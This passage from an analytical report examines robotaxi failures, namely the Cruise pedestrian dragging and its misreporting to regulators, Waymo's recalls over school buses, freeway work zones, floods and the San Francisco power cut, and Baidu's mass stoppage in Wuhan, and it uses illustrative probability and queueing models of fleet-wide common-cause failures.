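The Cruise car had tracked the woman for about 35 seconds by the time the Nissan hit her, and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Within a second of that collision, the tracking became intermittent, presumably because a person tumbling over a car roof looks little like the pedestrians the software had learned to recognise. The Cruise car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her.

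The car braked anyway, because its software had detected that something occupied the road ahead. In this respect it did better than Uber's, which had depended on classifying Elaine Herzberg consistently. Cruise's software went wrong in deciding what to do after the impact:

1. The collision detection system registered an impact.
2. To work out which part of the car had been involved, it looked up where the object had been just beforehand. The lidar could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.
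3. It therefore recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but this one triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, its stored map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and drove forward to find another.

Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If the software had avoided either error, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

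Failing to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this decision, because after a crash the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person. It in effect assumed that the car had hit someone, but it was wrong about where the person was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design could not cope with the situation.

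### A safety manoeuvre that needs working perception

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the company designed this post-crash manoeuvre to minimise safety risks and other disruption. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape between two cars, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again.

To choose between pulling over and staying still, the software relied on tracking data from just before the crash. Such data are less reliable just before a crash than at other times, because a car is more likely to hit something it has tracked badly. The car's body also blocked the lidar's view of the area underneath and close to the car. One camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

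The car eventually stopped because of a much simpler measurement. The woman trapped beneath it caused one of the rear wheels to turn out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Without this measurement, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software also misinterpreted the wheel data, but stopping was the right response to either a malfunction or a trapped person.

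Koopman argues that the car should have waited for advice from Cruise's remote assistance workers in Arizona. One of them connected within five seconds of the impact and later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". By then the car was already pulling over, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to move could have prevented the dragging entirely.

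Cruise had a reason to keep its cars moving, since the city had complained about earlier breakdowns that blocked traffic and emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. But waiting after a collision would have added little to the blockages. Based on figures from Teoh and colleagues, Cruise's driverless cars had roughly 120 incidents of any severity, most of them trivial. A five-minute wait after each would have blocked a lane for a total of about ten hours over two years.

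### What a human driver would have known

The first impact was probably excusable by human standards. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the woman. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop from this speed, or at least 3.1 seconds in total. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

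This is slightly too pessimistic, for the same reason as the NTSB's estimate in Tempe: it counts the car's full stopping time. Exponent itself calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman by braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The time available to respond to the Nissan's collision was therefore

2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds.

A driver who responded in 2 seconds might barely have stopped in time. Most drivers would have been slower, and some would not have noticed the Nissan's collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

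An automated car that had both the Nissan and the woman in view is harder to excuse. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. After they did, the Cruise car held its speed for more than a second and then gently accelerated. Once she landed in its lane, the car would have had to brake instantly to avoid her, but it had been able to detect the danger well before then.

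Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while the woman was crossing its lane, which he thinks may have broken California's rules on crosswalks. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and human drivers often rely on the same kind of prediction, but the extra speed left less time to react if something unexpected happened. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the car for reacting no faster than a human driver, although the industry promises faster reactions, and elsewhere excuses it for missing things that a human would have understood.

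The car compares much less favourably with a human driver after the impact. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car and then felt a bump would suspect that she was under it, even without seeing her there. The Nissan's driver did drive on, but probably knew that there had been a collision.

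### What Cruise told officials

The remote workers in Arizona had seen the car move, but this information did not reach the managers handling the crash. Cruise first classified the crash as minor. An engineer did not tell colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had done so.

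Overnight, executives had focused on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. According to Quinn Emanuel, those reports were wrong, but the executives kept to the same message after learning about the dragging. The communications team continued to tell reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. One employee wrote that senior leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner."

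More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October. Cruise staff planned to play the full video at those meetings and wait for questions, but an unreliable internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recall playing the full video, but an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish whether they had. When city officials watched the video without interruptions that afternoon, they noticed that the car had moved again, asked about it, and got an answer.

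NHTSA also required a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, and did so again a week later. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the first report, so it seems unlikely that the company planned to hide the dragging from that agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them.

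There are reasons to treat that conclusion cautiously. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors suspended the case for three years on condition that it complied with the agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). A company may settle even if it could win at trial, but the admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that Cruise merely relied too much on a video.

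The omission also matters for crash statistics that rely on these written accounts. Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and amended four to add missing details about the role or performance of the automation. It also had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and meet with the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle a separate complaint by the California Public Utilities Commission.

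### The recall and the end of the robotaxis

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles, so a repeat within a few weeks was unlikely. Still, Cruise could probably have reduced the risk with little downside by making every car stay still after a collision.

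On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. It doubted that the cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and it said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. The safety doubts would have remained even if Cruise had been completely open, though Quinn Emanuel calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, because of two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

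Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere on 26 October, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the Cruise recall report, the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had had the updated software. The update changed only the collision detection system, so it addressed the dragging but not the car's failure to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the woman.

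Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports. GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxis and focus on automation for privately owned cars. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

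GM's stated reasons were growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was probably not the only cause. But the crash had also delayed Cruise relative to its main competitor, Waymo, whose cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024 without a human driver.

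## Waymo's school buses and closed freeways, 2025–26

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems after a single crash, because any of them could have made the same error. Waymo's cars also share driving software. In 2025 and 2026, they repeatedly drove past school buses stopped for children and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo issued recalls for both errors, but its cars made both again after software updates.

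### Driving past a stopped bus

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. On most roads without a central divider, this applies to traffic in both directions.

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had only one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so it thought there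 had probably been similar incidents already.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The Austin district complained in a letter, quoted by GovTech, that "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended". Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

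### Getting out of the bus's way

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature to stop the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In these incidents it had the following effect:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for the school bus.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
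3. From this it concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It put clearing the way ahead of waiting, and the car drove past the bus.

The feature had existed for some time without causing these incidents, which began only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. As on the 737 MAX, an older part became dangerous when combined with a newer one.

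Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, presumably because they are impatient or haven't noticed the signals. Probably few have done it to get out of the bus's way, so this cause of the violation is new.

Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September, and the first incident it knows of happened on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for the next regular release, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions. In December, after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses, it declared a recall covering 3,067 cars.

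### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of an undivided road. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer a car's questions from a distance without steering it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

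Five human drivers passed the same bus, four while the Waymo was waiting and one just behind it. The Waymo did better than any of them by waiting, but it passed the bus too after it received the wrong answer.

This doesn't look like the fault Waymo described in its recall. The car stopped and asked the right question, and a person answered wrongly. Waymo relied on that person to be right, much as Uber relied on its operator. But the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent said no, or why the software needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight.

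On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The update may still have reduced the problem. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and about six months of the school year remained. To use invented numbers, if there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and the update cut the rate from two a week to one, another 26 weeks of school would bring 26 more. Most of the incidents would then come after the update, even though it had halved the rate.

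To measure the improvement, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for that number and about the role of remote assistance.

Waymo had said the update made its cars slow down properly and remain stationary, and by that standard the update failed. The company now says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed the problem. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, since schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

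### Cones and closed ramps

Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

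In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Failing to recognise the work zone is a perception error, but a car could also recognise it and still drive in because it gave priority to avoiding something else. Waymo does not identify the other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area, as saying that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". That would fit a car trying to get away from merging traffic, but a passenger can't see how the software ranked the hazards.

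Waymo updated its software to recognize work zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. It also expanded remote assistance for cars entering work zones. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the update.

The incursions started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

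On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones with people and equipment in them. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV said this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

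Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in the rest of the country while it evaluated its performance. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its taxis still run on other streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

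On 20 November Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo describes the circumstances as "unusual" in a statement quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had argued in June that work zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and that a service that could not reliably detect them was not ready for freeways. TNW is right that closures are routine, but the errors may still have been unusual if the cars handled thousands of other closures correctly. We can't determine whether they did from the count of incidents alone.

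### Floods and police officers

Two other recalls concern similar situations. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove on. The same day Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where they were likely to meet flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the paperwork in May.

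Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second of the two recalls Waymo announced on 20 November concerned intersections where police were directing traffic by hand. The cars could fail to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed this recall.

In all these cases, something temporary overrides the ordinary layout and rules of the road. A stop arm closes a lane for a minute or so, cones close it for a night, an officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and floodwater makes a normal lane unusable. People often improvise the signals and closures, and they rely on drivers to understand them. A driver who sees a gap in a line of cones, for example, usually knows not to drive through it.

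Waymo's filings show that, with the school buses and the flood, the car detected what was there and then did the wrong thing. For the work zones, Waymo names wrong priorities as one of two possible causes. In the terms that IIHS used for human crashes, many of these were errors of planning and deciding, and perfect sensors would not have prevented them. Part of the explanation may be that the cars rely more on their stored maps than on the cones in front of them, but Waymo does not say so in its filings on buses, floods and work zones. The published accounts of the hand-signal recall do not give a cause. Its similarity to the school-bus fault, in which the car stopped and then moved off too soon, suggests a shared cause but does not establish one.

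### One fault in thousands of cars

Let *p* be the chance that a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus when it meets one, and *N* the number of such encounters in a day across the whole fleet. Then

expected wrong passes per day = *pN*

and the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 1 − e^(−*pN*).

The table uses an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000 and assumes that each car meets one stopped bus on each of 180 school days. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000.

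| | One car | 3,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per day | 1 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected wrong passes per day | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | 0.01% | 26% | 86% |
| Expected wrong passes per school year | 0.018 | 54 | 360 |

A single driver with this fault would pass a bus wrongly about once in 56 years, and nobody would call that a bad driver. The fleet of 3,000 does it about once every three or four school days. Small-scale road testing would probably not reveal the fault, because ten test cars would have 1,800 encounters in a school year and only a 16 percent chance of even one wrong pass.

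The real figures also look small per car. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks covered by the 12 citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to drive that far. But some violations went uncited, so the true rate was higher.

A large number of human drivers with the same *p* would make as many wrong passes as the fleet. Sharing software doesn't by itself change the expected number of errors, but it does change how they cluster. Suppose ten cars pass each of 1,000 freeway closures, and each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly entering. The expected number of wrong entries is 10, whether or not the cars share software. If the drivers err independently, those entries will probably be at ten different closures. If instead one closure in 1,000 has a layout that the shared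 software can't handle, all ten cars that come to it will drive in.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause. Real cases will fall between the two extremes, because traffic and light differ from car to car. Waymo's record looks closer to the second, since 15 of the 24 freeway incidents it has listed happened on three days. Part of that clustering may arise only because many of its taxis use the same few freeways.

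Clustering is worse for the people working behind the cones, who may face several stray cars in one night. It should also make the errors easier to stop, because the company can reroute its other cars after the first one goes wrong, while a human driver who takes a wrong turn can't warn everyone else. But someone at the company has to notice the first error quickly, and on 18 May seven cars entered the closed area.

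A software release can also spread a fault to the whole fleet within days or weeks, as happened with the school buses in September 2025. Many cars can stop at once if something outside them that they all depend on fails, as happened in San Francisco that December.

### Correcting every car

People usually reply that shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo can update every car it has, whereas when one human driver learns not to pass school buses, other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school bus error exactly eight weeks after the first known incident. It owns the cars, so unlike Tesla, it does not depend on customers to install updates or leave them switched on. The cars also stay in service. ABC13 Houston had to correct *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which first said that Waymo was pulling almost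 4,000 cars off the road.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on the update working.

| Problem | What Waymo did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Updated all cars by 17 November 2025 | More incidents; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Planned freeway closures in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then made operational changes, from April 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
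| Freeway work zones | Updated all cars by 29 June 2026 | Eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Flooded roads | Restricted where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Police directing traffic | Updated the software before the November 2026 recall | Too early to tell |
| Closed freeway lanes | Stopped using freeways in November 2026 | No final remedy yet |

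The two software updates that have been in use long enough to judge did not fully fix the problems they addressed. Some of Waymo's older fixes may have worked better. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and over towed vehicles. Waymo has not had to recall its cars for those problems again, which suggests that the fixes worked. Road closures may be harder to fix because crews set them out in many different ways, while utility poles look much the same.

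An update corrects the cause that engineers have found, but the same violation can have other causes. The November 2025 update stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the stop arm, but a remote worker could still give a wrong answer. On the freeways, the incidents that led to the second recall began three months after the first update was complete. They may have involved closures that the update did not cover, or a later release may have undone part of the fix. It is unclear from the available accounts which happened.

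Restrictions are more dependable, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed lane on one. But they limit where the car drives without making it better at interpreting cones. They also move trips onto city streets, where human drivers have more crashes per mile.

By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters with closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that, after a new fix, its cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000. A fleet of thousands could collect those quickly, but Waymo's fleet is off the freeways until the company satisfies the DMV. Until then, Waymo will have to rely on simulation and a smaller number of test cars with specialists inside, who must monitor the automation, as the safety driver at Tempe failed to do.

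### Violations without crashes

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). That record is compatible with the violations, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, which if anything slightly improves the crash rate.

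Anyone watching only the crash rate can miss a dangerous habit for years. The invented fleet of 3,000 cars makes 54 wrong passes in a school year. If one in 1,000 of those passes injured a child, the fleet would injure a child this way about once in 18 years.

Waymo pointed out in its recall filing that the cars' sensors were fully working as they passed the buses, and that the cars could still detect and avoid people. A car that tracks every child it can see is probably less dangerous than a driver who never noticed the bus, but its sensors can't see through the bus, and a child may step out from in front of it.

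The absence of freeway collisions is also weak evidence. If each incursion has a chance *p* of causing a collision, the chance of 11 incursions without one is (1 − *p*)^11, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.24. Waymo's 11 incidents in October and November are therefore compatible with any risk from almost zero to nearly one collision in four incursions, and the range would be wider if incidents on the same night had a common cause. A collision in a work zone could also be much worse than the average crash in Waymo's statistics, because the car may be travelling at freeway speed and the workers are on foot.

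## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many Waymo cars that should have kept moving stood at intersections, waiting for a remote worker to respond to a query. This was the opposite of the error at school buses and closed freeways, where Waymo's cars kept moving when they should have stopped.

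### An afternoon and evening without signals

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) described what happened that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

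| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark. Waymo says its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic, and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
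| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | A Waymo is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher calls Waymo and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that fit the state's definition, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, though some news reports described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that after over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars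 and that first responders moved two more. The city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted, but at a minimum of two minutes each they add up to at least 53 hours. The count of stops includes some ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often a dark signal stopped a car. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

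The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stopped Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record every incident, so the true total is probably higher. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

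The power cut would have jammed the streets even without driverless cars, and the city concedes it can't fully separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut. But the ambulance and the two fire crews were each held up by a particular Waymo.

### What a remote assistant can do

Waymo explained its remote assistance in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of workers, called agents. An available agent with the right certification looks at what the car sees and responds. The agent may answer a simple question, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car decides whether to use the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. An exchange normally takes seconds.

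Agents do not watch the cars continuously, and they cannot brake or steer to avoid a crash. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto a freeway shoulder at 2 mph, but it had used the tool only in training. Agents can, however, help after a crash. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

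About 70 agents, working from Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is not obviously too few, because Waymo told Markey that a car that requests help usually resolves the problem itself before an agent replies, so a slow reply often does no harm. But at traffic signals that had lost power, Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an agent's reply.

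### Why the queue grew

Suppose that each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can handle 140 a minute, and that the whole fleet normally sends 100 a minute. Only the number of agents is a real figure. If the cars send requests independently, the number of requests per minute typically varies by about 10 either way (the square root of 100). It would exceed 140 in only about one minute in 16,000, and the agents would clear the excess almost at once.

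Now suppose a power cut adds 60 requests a minute:

growth of the queue = 160 − 140 = 20 requests a minute

After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 400 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.9 minutes to reach an agent. A 60 percent rise in requests has increased the wait from seconds to minutes. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then hundreds of cars are standing in the road.

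Waymo has not published its real request rates or explained why the surge began five hours after the first signals failed. The surge came at about nightfall, when dark signals may be harder to interpret, and after traffic had had all afternoon to build up. In an earlier statement, reproduced by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on "local connectivity" was also to blame, but the January filing mentions only the volume of requests. A queue can't explain the car outside the substation at 2:20 pm, because by Waymo's account the agents were still keeping up then.

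Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". He seems mostly right, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, and Waymo let them keep sending requests to its agents for nearly an hour after the agents had fallen behind.

Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo kept operating partly so that passengers could finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips at 3 pm, when its own depots had lost power, and still let the existing ones finish.

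### A thousand cars, one cause

A fleet's average number of failures does not measure its risk of a common-cause failure such as this one. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, the fleet averages one stopped car a day, whether the cars stop independently or all stop together on an average of one day in 1,000.

| | Each car stops independently | One cause stops every car |
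|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more stop | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| How often ten or more stop | Once in 25,000 years | Once in under 3 years |
| Number stopped on such a day | Almost always 10 or 11 | 1,000 |

If cars failed independently, a company could keep a few tow trucks and almost never run short, but if the failures shared a cause, the trucks would sit unused for nearly three years and then be needed for 1,000 cars in one day.

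Most real fleets face both independent and shared causes of failure. Engineers sometimes use a beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes. If it is 10 percent, an average of one car still stops each day, but the chance that the whole fleet stops on a given day is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. That is about once in 27 years, still roughly a thousand times as often as independent failures would stop even ten cars on the same day. Even a small fraction of shared-cause failures therefore accounts for most of the risk that many cars stop on the same day, and years of ordinary operation may show no sign of it.

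The San Francisco power cut confronted hundreds of cars with the same problem, and they all depended on the same pool of agents. Waymo had spread those agents over four sites so that one site could take over if another failed, and the blackout therefore did not put them out of action. Having several sites does not help with a surge in questions, however, because they all serve one queue. City supervisors criticised the use of agents in the Philippines, but distance was probably a minor problem. Signals take about a quarter of a second to travel between those agents and the cars, while a two-minute wait for an agent is 480 times as long.

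The power cut also increased the need for clear roads. In the 24 hours from 8 am, the fire department received 801 calls, including some about people trapped in lifts, compared with an average of 507.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Three months later, a larger share of another company's cars may have failed in a simpler way. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some standing in the middle lanes of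 ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk condition, and they stopped where they were. The same report says several vehicles ran into the back of them. Baidu had still not published a detailed cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

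If that account is correct, the Wuhan failure is close to the right-hand column of the table, because one lost connection stopped many cars at once. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they can pull over. That is a better design for a ring road, provided it works when dozens of cars need to pull over at the same time.

### Safer for the car, worse for the city

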